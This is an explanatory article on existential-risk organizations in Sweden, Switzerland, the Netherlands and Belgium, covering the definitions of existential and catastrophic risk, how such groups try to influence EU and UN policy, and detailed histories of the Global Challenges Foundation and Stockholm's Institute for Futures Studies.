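# Existential-risk organizations in continental Europe and their work on EU and UN policy

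## What these organizations are and how they reach the EU and the UN

Existential-risk organizations study dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or end its history, and many of them try to persuade governments to act on those dangers. The academic field behind them is young. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a catalogue of scholarly literature for the field's two main terms and found that output rose from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Most of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Continental Europe has fewer organizations. Seven of them, in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Belgium, have tried since 2012 to raise the subject with the European Union and the United Nations, or have done research that bears on it.

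### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are global and terminal, and Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

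The second half of that definition includes cases where people survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable, and he did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk. He added that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable.

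Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used "global catastrophic risk" loosely for a risk of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", with existential risks as an especially severe subset. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage is too small to count, while an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion counts even if some region escapes. They deliberately left the definition vague between those points. The *Global Catastrophic Risks* page of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre to which both editors belonged, repeats the figures and also sets no exact threshold. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, and the book's examples include the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and both world wars.

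Later writers set thresholds anyway, and these differ widely. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Shulman and Thornley's economic and philosophical case for prevention, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, sets the threshold at no fewer than 5 billion deaths, which is 500 times higher. By that standard, no global catastrophe has ever occurred. A policy paper's probability of "global catastrophe" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which threshold the paper uses.

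The definition of existential risk is also disputed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys the possible definitions and asks, among other things, whether to judge a catastrophe by how the future actually turns out or by the prospects at the time. Suppose a disaster leaves a few thousand survivors who, against long odds, rebuild. It would not be an existential catastrophe if judged by the outcome, but it might be if judged by the prospects at the time. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom sets the bar needlessly high and demotes historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category. The complaint has some force as a point about emphasis, though the wider term exists to cover such events. UN documents written with the Simon Institute, one of the seven organizations, use their own definitions.

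In plain terms, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover.

### Why the difference matters for policy

A government might have to choose between reducing the risk of nuclear war and building refuges, which are well-stocked shelters from which a small group could restart civilization. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years and about a 0.1% chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe. On those estimates, humanity would eventually recover from about 49 in 50 such wars, though each could still kill billions. Arms control therefore looks like an excellent way to save lives but a comparatively weak way to prevent extinction.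 Refuges would save few of the people now alive, but they look better for preventing extinction because even a small group of survivors might be enough for humanity to recover.

Ord's percentages are one scholar's judgement, and they overstate the contrast, because a nuclear war that humanity survives would still leave it less able to withstand the next disaster, as Shulman and Thornley concede. The ranking still depends on the goal, so an adviser's recommendations are usable only if she says which goal she has in mind.

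The same authors also reach a conclusion relevant to how such groups should talk to officials. Longtermism, the view that affecting the far future is a key moral priority, would in principle justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in existential risk. They think no democratic government could keep such a policy, and they argue that none needs to, because measures against these risks can be worth their cost for the American lives they save. They estimate that a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, each with at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, the expected number of American lives saved is about 181,500. At $7 million a life, the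 lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years.

The weakest part of the argument is the figure of 0.1 points, which is defended as plausible but not measured. If the other assumptions hold, the package pays for itself only above about 0.06 points. Those assumptions are deliberately conservative, though, and more usual values for a life and for the discount rate would lower that threshold considerably. If the argument is even roughly right, a group can press for prevention on behalf of people alive today, without appealing to the far future.

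### The seven organizations

| Name | Base | Founded | Type | First subject | Present subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation | Stockholm | 2012 | Foundation | The most pressing global risks and how to govern them | Climate, biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, military AI, asteroids |
| Institute for Futures Studies | Stockholm | 1973 | Research institute | Long-term change in Swedish society | Social science and philosophy, including duties to future generations |
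| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Geneva | 2021 | Think tank | Catastrophic risk and future generations at the UN | International governance of AI |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Amsterdam | 2021 | Public-awareness group | All existential risks | Existential risk from AI |
| Pour Demain | Bern | 2021 | Think tank | Emerging technologies, including AI and biosecurity | AI policy in Switzerland and the EU |
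| Swiss Existential Risk Initiative | Switzerland | 2021 | Research-training programme | All existential risks | Existential risks, AI among them |
| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | About 2022 | Think tank | Emerging technologies and their long-term effects | Advanced AI and other emerging technologies |

The newer groups have mostly moved towards AI. The Global Challenges Foundation, the oldest organization founded specifically for these risks, has kept a broad list, and the five subjects in the table come from its *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026). A foundation that worked strictly on existential rather than catastrophic risk might have left out two of them, because Bostrom's 2002 examples of global but endurable risks include threats to biodiversity and moderate global warming.

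### How outsiders reach EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can each amend a proposal and must both agree to it. In Parliament, a committee appoints one member, the rapporteur, to steer the file and draft amendments, and the other political groups appoint "shadows" to negotiate with the rapporteur. In the Council, officials work through the text article by article before ministers take a position. The Council usually needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle most differences in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council formally adopt the result.

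After a law is adopted, the work returns to the Commission, which writes detailed rules under powers the law delegates to it, issues guidelines and enforces some laws directly. A group that lost an argument over an article may win part of it back at this stage, because the rules and guidelines spell out what the law's broad phrases mean in practice. The Commission also publishes strategies on its own authority, which can direct money and staff but create no legal duties for companies or citizens.

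Outsiders can contribute to EU policy through both the Commission and Parliament. The Commission holds public consultations before major proposals, invites comments on the finished proposal, and usually invites comments on its draft detailed rules too. It publishes the replies. It also convenes expert groups, which it lists in a public register. Their members may be individuals, organizations or national authorities, and their advice is not binding. Parliament is more informal, and any group may write to a rapporteur and offer the text of an amendment. Members with small staffs often welcome text that is ready to use.

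Organizations that lobby the EU institutions list their aims, their finances and the files they follow in the Transparency Register. Commissioners and senior Commission officials meet only registered lobbyists, and they must publish records of those meetings, as must members of the European Parliament. Each meeting record gives the date, the names of the parties and a subject line, but not what either side said or whether anyone changed their mind.

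The Council is harder to reach from Brussels than the Commission or Parliament, because national governments largely form its positions in their capitals. A Dutch or Swedish group can approach its own government, but a Swiss group has no government on the Council, since Switzerland is not an EU member state. It must rely on the Commission, Parliament or allies in member states.

### How outsiders reach UN texts

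At the UN, states write the important texts. For a major General Assembly document, the Assembly's president normally appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators. They circulate a first version, called the zero draft, then collect objections and issue revisions until no state is willing to block the text or states settle it by vote. Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, but they can create new bodies, request reports and establish wording that diplomats quote for years.

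UN staff work before and after these negotiations. Secretariats draft the reports that states have requested, commission studies from outside researchers and choose which concepts go into background papers. A small institute can often influence this work more easily than the negotiations, because it may be able to supply an expert on a subject where the responsible office has none. But a definition in a secretariat's report does not commit any government, so influence on UN staff should not be counted as influence on states.

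Non-governmental organizations can apply for consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council. A committee of 19 states screens the applications and can hold one up for years by asking further questions. Organizations with this status get passes to UN buildings and can submit written statements. In many negotiations, a wider range of groups can also submit written comments, and any group can invite diplomats to a briefing. Briefings are most useful to small delegations, in which a few people cover dozens of subjects.

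The General Assembly and the Security Council sit in New York, where states settle the UN's budget, agree on broad political declarations such as the 2024 Pact for the Future, and create most new UN bodies. More of the specialized work happens in Geneva, where the Human Rights Council adopts its resolutions, the World Health Organization's members meet each year to set health rules, and states negotiate on disarmament and biological weapons. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) is also based in Geneva.

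UN work can pass through both Geneva and New York. The Sendai Framework is the UN agreement on disaster risk reduction for 2015 to 2030. States prepared it largely in Geneva, adopted it in Sendai, Japan, and then endorsed it through the General Assembly in New York. The Assembly also created the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York, and governments first met for it in Geneva in July 2026. An institute in Geneva is therefore close to the technical work but not to many of the decisions that authorize it.

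### A four-step test of influence

Advocacy groups that depend on grants have a reason to claim success, and officials may thank them only out of politeness. This section therefore separates four claims of success, from weakest to strongest.

1. **The group took part.** Evidence is usually plentiful: a published consultation reply, a speakers' list, membership of an expert group, a meeting in the Transparency Register. It establishes access.
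2. **An official document cites it.** Here the document itself is the evidence, and the place of the citation matters. A reference that supports a recommendation counts for more than one footnote among two hundred.
3. **Wording or a provision changed in its direction.** This takes at least two dated versions of the text, plus a proposal from the group that came before the change. An unusual phrase that turns up in both is much better evidence than a shared theme.
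4. **The change would not have happened without it.** This requires knowledge of what the negotiators would otherwise have done: internal drafts and emails, accounts from several people who were in the room, or proof that nobody else had asked for the same thing.

Suppose a think tank asks the Commission to make companies report a certain kind of accident. The Commission's proposal contains no such duty, but the final law does. The two texts and the think tank's dated letter are enough to reach the third step. But if two national governments and thirty other respondents had also asked for the duty, the public documents would look the same whether the letter was decisive or made no difference.

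This is usually the case, which is why evidence for the fourth step is so scarce. Trilogues and informal UN consultations are held in private. EU law gives the public a right to request documents, with exceptions for those whose release would undermine the institutions' decision-making. The UN Secretariat has no comparable legal duty to release documents. Participants' memories help, but each participant saw only part of the process and may have an interest in how it is described.

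The steps also do not always come in order. An official may copy a paragraph from a briefing note without citing it, so a text can reach the third step without the second. Secrecy makes inflated claims hard to disprove, but it can also hide real influence, so a group that cannot prove the fourth step may still have achieved it.

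## The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm

The investor Laszlo Szombatfalvy founded the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012 with a gift of SEK 500 million, then about US$75 million. As a student in post-war Budapest, he had switched from law to art studies, the least politically sensitive subject at the time. He became a professional illusionist, fled to Sweden in 1956, went to business school and made his fortune on the stock market, according to the foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. He died in 2022.

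The foundation grew out of his 2009 book *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, which applied his ideas about managing risk to global dangers. He believed that politicians had never asked what probability of a global catastrophe was acceptable, because scientists and journalists concentrated on the most likely outcomes. He also believed that nobody could act on the answer, because no institution could make global decisions. The foundation therefore took on two tasks, which the Stockholm School of Economics' *About the Global Challenges Foundation* describes as spreading knowledge of the risks and stimulating research on better global governance. The early board included Margot Wallström, a former EU commissioner, and the environmental scientist Johan Rockström. The foundation also backed a course at the school that was to reach about 3,000 students over ten years.

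The foundation's history page lists the founding gift but not the current endowment or yearly spending. The 2026 annual report lists Anja Olin-Pape as head of programmes, Eva Mineur as head of climate and sustainability, and Anna Möller-Loswick as head of common security.

### Twelve risks with "infinite impact"

The foundation's first widely known publication, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), set out to list every danger that could end civilization and that people could do something about. Dennis Pamlin managed the project for the foundation, and Stuart Armstrong was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

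The project team began with the academic literature and kept the dangers for which at least one publication estimated a large enough impact. They then discarded any whose probability or effects people cannot change, and compared the rest with the priorities of leading organizations. In January 2014 they held two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with people from finance at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. The participants removed no risks and added one, the collapse of the global economic and political system.

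Pamlin and Armstrong chose risks for the list partly by whether people could act on them. They left out nearby gamma-ray bursts because no countermeasure exists. They also left out tsunamis and chemical pollution, which they considered too limited, and population growth, because it does its damage through other risks, such as climate change.

*12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* defines an impact as "infinite" if all human life ends, or if civilization collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers. This is close to Bostrom's concept of existential risk but somewhat narrower. A comfortable world that stagnated forever could be an existential catastrophe for Bostrom, but not an infinite impact. A disaster reaches the "infinite threshold" when it is big enough to set off a chain of events that leads first to the collapse of civilization and later to an infinite impact.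 For pandemics and ecological collapse, the researchers looked for estimates of events that would kill, or bring suffering to, at least two billion people.

The study defined risk as probability multiplied by impact, so calling a loss "infinite" makes the risk infinite at any probability above zero. A super-volcano with a probability of 0.00003% would then be as great a risk as an AI disaster with a probability of 10%. Anyone who wants to rank such risks has to rely on the probabilities alone, which were the weakest part of the study.

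Pamlin, who wrote the chapter on probabilities, mostly collected existing estimates. These cover the next 100 years, or the next 200 for climate change.

| Risk | Reaching the infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | Good physical data, but few studies give probabilities |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | Few estimates for full-scale war; much of the evidence is secret |
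| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | Very few estimates for the worst cases |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | None given | Few studies of a full collapse |
| Global system collapse | None given | None given | No estimate found |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | Many calculations with published methods |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | Frequency of past eruptions |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | Calculations about use in war |
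| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | Some expert estimates |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | Guesses by a small group of interested experts |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | Best guesses by experts |
| Bad future global governance | None given | None given | No estimate found |

Pamlin acknowledged that these numbers were rough and expected that some might change by orders of magnitude. He graded each risk by how well researchers understood the steps leading to disaster, how much data they had and what kind of estimate existed. He published the figures anyway because he suspected that the lack of numbers was one reason so few people took an interest.

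The two columns differ most for pandemics, where the second figure is 50,000 times smaller than the first. Pamlin reasoned that survivors could rebuild because a disease leaves infrastructure and ecosystems intact. By his figures, one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in an infinite impact. Toby Ord, whom Pamlin and Armstrong thank in the report, later also put full-scale nuclear war at about 5% a century, but his figure for an existential catastrophe was 20 times higher than Pamlin's. Ord and Pamlin could disagree by that much, despite belonging to the same small circle, because no data exist to settle the question.

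The figures for AI are the same in both columns because most experts assumed that an AI able to cross the threshold would then cause an infinite impact. The AI range starts at zero, so it is barely an estimate, yet its upper end far exceeds the other figures for infinite impact, which add up to only about 0.14%.

### The car-crash comparison

A year later the foundation published a second study, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, this time by outside researchers from the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016). Its most quoted claim was that human extinction is "more than five times" as likely as a road accident to kill the average American.

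In the United States, about 1 person in 9,395 (roughly 0.011%) dies in a car crash each year, which comes to about 1.06% over a century. The researchers assumed a 0.1% annual risk of extinction. The chance of surviving 100 such years is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the chance of extinction is about 9.5%. Since extinction kills everyone, each person's chance of dying that way is the same as the chance that it happens. On these inputs, extinction is about nine times as likely a cause of death as a car crash, so the claim of "more than five times" was cautious.

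The 0.1% came from the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern's team held that a person's welfare counts equally whenever she lives, and they discounted future welfare only for the possibility that nobody would be alive to enjoy it. For their model, they assumed a 0.1% chance of that each year. Taken as a forecast, a constant risk of that size would give humanity less than 1 chance in 20,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed.

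In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, traced how the assumption came to be reported as a finding. The body of the report said that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A full-page quotation elsewhere in the report called the number an "estimate", and *The Atlantic* built an article around it. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, the Global Priorities Project published an erratum that accepted the criticism and linked to it. *The Atlantic* corrected its article too, but its correction note misprinted 0.1% as ".01".

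Other outlets had meanwhile made different errors. In the *Fortune* article *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die in an Extinction Event*, Geier (2016) converted a 1 in 120 lifetime risk of dying in a crash to 1.2% instead of about 0.8%. He also wrongly placed the foundation in Britain and called it the Global Challenges Forum.

Sandman thought that the error hardly affected the researchers' main point, which was that people take precautions against unlikely car crashes and should do the same for unlikely catastrophes. He is right that the case for precaution does not depend on a factor of five. But the comparison with car crashes depends on the borrowed number, because it holds only if the yearly risk of extinction is above about 0.053%, or 5.2% a century. As a rough check, the figures in Pamlin's table, excluding AI, make an infinite impact about one-eighth as likely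 as death in a car crash over the same century, even counting collapses that some people would survive. For the total to reach 5.2%, the AI figure would have to be in the upper half of its range of zero to 10%. The foundation's own earlier study therefore supported the headline only for readers who already thought that AI was very dangerous.

### The New Shape Prize

In 2016 the foundation also turned to its other task and announced a US$5 million competition, the New Shape Prize, for new ways to make global decisions about catastrophic risks. The US$5 million was roughly 7% of Szombatfalvy's original gift. The competition drew over 2,700 entries from 122 countries, and the foundation describes it as the world's largest social science competition. In May 2018 the foundation chose three winners, who reportedly received US$1.8 million between them.

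In one winning entry, the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros, the environmental scientist Arthur Dahl and the lawyer Maja Groff proposed rewriting the UN Charter. They wanted a General Assembly that could pass binding laws on a limited set of global problems, and in which some countries' votes would count more than others'. An executive council without vetoes would replace the Security Council. Natalie Samarasinghe, then head of the United Nations Association in Britain, proposed that the UN hand over much of its work to others and give groups outside government a larger part in its decisions. The entrepreneur Soushiant Zanganehpour proposed that ordinary people around the world deliberate on global problems, with AI helping to sort and combine their ideas.

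The winners received 36% of the advertised sum, leaving US$3.2 million unawarded. The foundation's history page does not explain the difference. The judges may have thought that no entry deserved the full prize, or the foundation may have kept money back to develop the ideas further.

No government has adopted any of the three designs, but work on the ideas continued. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff turned their entry into a book, which Cambridge University Press published in 2020. Lopez-Claros went on to lead the Global Governance Forum, a group that campaigns for changes to the UN Charter and that the foundation now supports. Zanganehpour started a company, Swae, that sells software for collecting and refining proposals from an organization's staff or members. The prize therefore mainly produced a network of advocates, which is a reasonable result for a foundation that wants a long campaign,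 but far from the new decision-making structures it had asked for.

Groff also became the convenor of the Climate Governance Commission, which the foundation has supported. The commission's co-chairs included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Rockström, an early member of the foundation's board. In a 2023 report, the commission asked the UN General Assembly to declare a planetary emergency and set up a platform to coordinate the response. It also favoured an international court for the environment in the longer run. States did not declare such an emergency in the Pact for the Future, adopted in 2024.

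### The 2026 report

The foundation's annual reports have likewise shifted their focus from measuring risks to reforming institutions. Jens Orback warned in the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) that COVID-19 would not be the last pandemic, and he called for "new forms of global governance, firmly rooted in equity and rule of law". The 2026 edition covers five risks.

Manjana Milkoreit of the University of Oslo wrote its chapter on climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system shift abruptly and often irreversibly. David Obura, who chairs the main intergovernmental body on biodiversity, covered ecological collapse. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined how conflicts in cyberspace and outer space could escalate to nuclear war. The political scientist Denise Garcia covered the use of AI in military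 decisions, and Romana Kofler of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs wrote the chapter on asteroids.

Several authors are close to the foundation. Rockström and Fatima Denton, who wrote the opening chapter together, co-chair the Earth Commission, a scientific body. The foundation counts both the commission and SIPRI among its partners. The chapters are expert essays from within the foundation's network, so they are poor evidence that outsiders share its priorities. Kofler's chapter shows only that the foundation can get a UN official to write for it.

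The selection is also hard to reconcile with the 2015 table. The foreword introduces the five as today's most threatening catastrophic risks. Yet pandemics are missing, although Pamlin gave them a 5% chance of reaching the infinite threshold, while asteroids, at 0.01%, have a chapter. AI appears only in its military uses, although the 2015 study dealt with machines that escape human control. The selection makes more sense as a set of risks whose governance the foundation has something to say about, with asteroids as its example of governance that works.

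At the end of 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth in December 2032. By 29 January 2025, astronomers put the probability of impact at 1.3%. An international warning network has to alert governments once the probability passes 1%, and the UN's space office informed every member state. It was the first time an asteroid had met the criteria for an alert. A group of 20 space agencies began to consider whether anyone should prepare a mission to deflect it. The probability peaked at 3.1%, and by 24 February astronomers had lowered it to 0.004% after further observations.

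Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, who wrote the conclusion, compare this with the possible collapse of the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north. They consider that risk far higher, yet no threshold obliges anyone to respond to it. The contrast is accurate, but it makes the remedy look easier than it is. Nobody profits from asteroids, a few agencies can do the tracking, and an object about 60 metres across threatens a city at most. Slowing climate change requires most of the world's governments to impose costs on their own voters and industries, and a better warning system would not remove that difficulty.

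The recommendations call for three "shifts". International bodies should address connected risks together and plan ahead for them. States should obey the rules they have made and fill the gaps in international law. Poorer countries should have more say in decisions. Few diplomats would object to such broad phrasing, but the projects the foundation supports under each heading are more specific. The United Nations University's policy research centre wants a UN commissioner for future generations, and the Brazilian Igarapé Institute is exploring a global council on climate and nature. The British group Article 36 is working for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Ecocide International wants the International Criminal Court to prosecute severe environmental destruction.

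### Whether states would ever agree

The governments with the most to lose from the foundation's programme can block it. The foundation supports a coalition named after Article 109 of the UN Charter, which allows states to call a conference to review the Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members can call one, and no permanent member can veto the call. But any change the conference agreed would take effect only if two-thirds of all member states, including all five permanent members, ratified it. Lopez-Claros and his co-authors would therefore need China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States to give up their vetoes voluntarily. States have never held a review conference, and since 1945 they have amended the Charter only to enlarge two UN councils and adjust the voting rules to match.

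The Global Challenges Foundation concedes much of this, calling change on this scale "hard, slow and rarely linear". It replies that some institutions adapt from within while new networks try out alternatives alongside them, and that coalitions of willing states can go ahead without the rest. On this view, a design that is impossible today is still worth having, because a crisis may suddenly make governments want one.

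This answer works better for some of the foundation's projects than for others. Willing states can conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for everyone, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, although it would do little to restrain the main military powers if they refused to sign. Rewriting the UN Charter takes more than a group of willing states, so the foundation is counting on a future crisis. Its answer is hard to test there, because the foundation can always describe a lack of progress as preparation.

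The programme could also be dangerous if it succeeded, because a body strong enough to force every country to cut emissions or disarm would be worth capturing. The last of the 12 risks in the 2015 study was bad global governance, and one of its examples was a worldwide totalitarian state. Pamlin replied that the present system leaves so much room for improvement that the world could do much better without adding to the danger. He also thought it would take something extraordinary to establish a failed global regime, because nations will do almost anything to protect their sovereignty. That is somewhat reassuring about tyranny, but the same attachment to sovereignty obstructs the reforms the foundation wants.

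## The Institute for Futures Studies and its work on future generations

The Institute for Futures Studies, Stockholm's other institution in this field, is a research foundation that grew out of a Swedish government office. It is much older than the Global Challenges Foundation and was not set up to deal with catastrophes. Its staff of about 100 study topics from gang crime to the ethics of climate change. A moral philosopher has led it since 2014 and has made duties to future generations one of its main subjects.

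### From government office to research foundation

In 1971 the Swedish government asked a commission under Alva Myrdal, a cabinet minister, how the country should study the future. *Choosing Futures*, a historical article about Myrdal's work, traces the Social Democrats' interest in the subject to the central place of the welfare state in their politics. On the commission's advice, the government created a Secretariat for Futures Studies in 1973 and placed it in the Prime Minister's Office. Its first studies covered working life, energy, natural resources and Sweden's place in the world. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *History of the Institute*, they were meant to support strategic planning and public debate.

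In 1980 the Secretariat became a unit of a state research council. *Framtidens fragmentering* (2023), a Lund University thesis on its early years, finds that this move ended the Secretariat's ties to political planning. The government made it an independent institute in 1987. It was therefore closest to political power in its first seven years, long before it took up existential risk.

The government still appoints the institute's nine board members, according to the *About us* page. In April 2026 it chose Tobias Krantz, a former minister for higher education and research, to chair the board until the end of 2031, the Institute for Futures Studies announced. The board hires the director, who writes a research programme covering four to six years. Most of the institute's money comes from grants that its researchers win in competition with universities, and the state adds a grant from its budget.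 The institute's *Funding* page lists the EU, Swedish research councils, the national agencies for civil contingencies and psychological defence, and the Global Challenges Foundation among its funders for 2025.

According to its annual report, *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025), the institute had 108 employees and 74 projects in 2024, and its research came to SEK 74 million, up from SEK 62 million the year before. Its largest theme is social conditions in Sweden, which includes a study that follows immigrants' children through Swedish schools and has a European grant of SEK 40.3 million.

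The institute's statutes give it the task of "conducting futures studies, long-term analysis and associated activities" to stimulate discussion of society's risks and opportunities. They do not commit it to any outcome, whereas an advocacy group decides what it wants changed and then looks for evidence and allies. Research councils, which judge proposals on scientific quality, decide much of what the institute can study. The institute says in its programmes that it wants to influence policy, but a research institute seldom proposes the wording of a law, so the third step of the four-step test is hard to apply to it.

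### The turn under Gustaf Arrhenius

The institute's research topics have changed with its directors. Lena Sommestad, an economic historian who took over in 1999, concentrated on the ageing population. Joakim Palme, a sociologist, turned to welfare, and Peter Hedström then turned to segregation and large-scale social change. When Hedström left in 2014, his research programme moved to Linköping University. That September, the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study (SCAS, 2014) announced that Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher at Stockholm University, would become director on 1 November.

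*Which Future?* (Arrhenius 2016) set out the programme for 2015 to 2020, which had five themes: responsibility to future generations, democracy, new technologies and the future of humanity, discrimination, and equality. The first theme starts from a gap in existing theories of justice. These theories usually address how to divide benefits and burdens among a given group of people, but climate policy affects how many people will live and who they will be, so there is no given group.

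Existential risk came under the heading of new technologies. Arrhenius suggested that it might be "one of the great, neglected questions of our time", because so many future lives depend on it. He cited a 2008 survey in which experts on global catastrophes gave humanity a 19% chance of not surviving the century. That is almost twice the total for all the risks in Pamlin's 2015 table, even using the top of its range for AI.

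Arrhenius did not rely on such numbers. He argued that ordinary risk analysis needs a full list of possible outcomes with fairly well-known probabilities, and that no such list exists for future technologies. A technology may also avert one disaster and cause another. For example, releasing sulphur particles into the atmosphere to block sunlight might limit global warming but could be catastrophic. The programme therefore asked which areas of research deserved priority and whether some should not be developed at all. It planned to work on this with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Anders Sandberg, a former senior research fellow there who works on global catastrophic risk, later joined the Stockholm institute, according to his staff page, *Anders Sandberg*.

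In June 2018 the board extended Arrhenius's appointment to 2026, according to the institute's *Gustaf Arrhenius receives prolonged appointment as director of the institute* (2018). His current programme, "Humanity's path forward", runs from 2021 to 2026 and covers future generations, democracy, technology and society. The part on future generations is mainly about climate. Arrhenius's *Mänsklighetens vägval*, the Swedish text of the programme, lists seven headings for this part, including climate ethics, health and obstacles to climate action, and none mentions extinction. His term and the programme both end this year, and since earlier directors brought their own subjects, the institute's interest in the distant future may depend on whom the board chooses next.

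### Climate Ethics and Future Generations

The institute's largest project on future people was Climate Ethics and Future Generations, a six-year programme. The research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond approved it in 2017 with a grant of SEK 40.93 million, or about €4.26 million. The institute's *Unique research project on climate ethics and future generations* announced a core group of 26 people from Europe, the United States and Australia, including the philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves and the economist Partha Dasgupta. Arrhenius led the programme with Krister Bykvist and Göran Duus-Otterström.

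By the end of the programme, the core group had 33 researchers, about half of them based at the institute. They came from philosophy, economics, political science, sociology and demography, and held 32 workshops and four conferences. The funder published the final report together with the original project description as *Climate ethics and future generations* (Arrhenius, 2017). The report gives a total of 231 articles, 70 book chapters and 11 books published or accepted. The books include *Moral Uncertainty* and *What We Owe Future People*. Nineteen further projects with their own funding grew out of the programme.

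Most results in population ethics were negative. The field's impossibility theorems, which show that widely shared convictions about the value of future lives contradict one another, also hold when a policy's outcomes are uncertain.

The work on climate justice was more constructive. The researchers found that two familiar principles, that polluters should pay and that those who benefited from pollution should pay, withstand objections better than commonly assumed. They also examined whether to count emissions in the country that consumes a product instead of the one that makes it. This would be fairer, because richer consumers would answer for more of the damage. But it might do less for the climate, because more of the emissions would be outside the control of the state responsible for them.

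The programme also surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, China and Korea. Respondents were concerned about future generations and did not value people's well-being less merely because it lay in the future. But many doubted that policies for the future would work as promised. In related work on global warming and public debt, people's willingness to make sacrifices depended more on their trust in politics than on how concerned they were.

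Respondents who expected future generations to be richer were more willing to make sacrifices, contrary to the common argument in economics that people today should sacrifice less if their descendants will be richer. Perhaps optimists are more inclined to believe that a policy will work. The answers may also overstate how much people would give up, since saying yes in a survey requires no actual sacrifice. This matters less when comparing trusting and distrustful respondents, since both groups answered under the same conditions.

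If the finding about trust is right, governments may win more support for long-term policies by showing that earlier ones worked than by appealing to the interests of people not yet born.

### Giving future people a say

Future generations cannot vote on many decisions that will affect them. *Which Future?* asked whether a country should have an ombudsperson for future generations, and whether that would be compatible with democracy. This is part of what political theorists call the boundary problem, the question of who is entitled to take part in which decisions. Only city residents could vote in Stockholm's referendum on a congestion charge, though many people commuted in from surrounding municipalities. Another referendum could not have settled who should vote, because someone would first have had to decide who could vote in that one.

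Arrhenius and the philosopher Robert Goodin compared two principles for deciding who should have a vote, in an article that the 2024 annual report summarizes. The "all affected" principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, while the "all subjected" principle limits it to people the law binds. Read strictly, the second principle would allow only sausage makers to vote on a Bavarian law about sausage making, even though the law exists to protect consumers. If it also covered everyone who *might* make sausages in Bavaria, the whole world could vote. Arrhenius and Goodin concluded that being bound by a law is just one way of being affected by it. On their view, resident foreigners, convicted criminals and people abroad whom a law affects strongly enough should also have a vote.

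The broader principle also seems to favour future people, since today's decisions about nuclear waste will affect them for as long as 100,000 years. Yet the climate ethics programme found that, when applied across generations, the principle can lead to the "repugnant conclusion", the view that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. Anyone who uses the principle to justify representing future people therefore also has to address this problem in population ethics.

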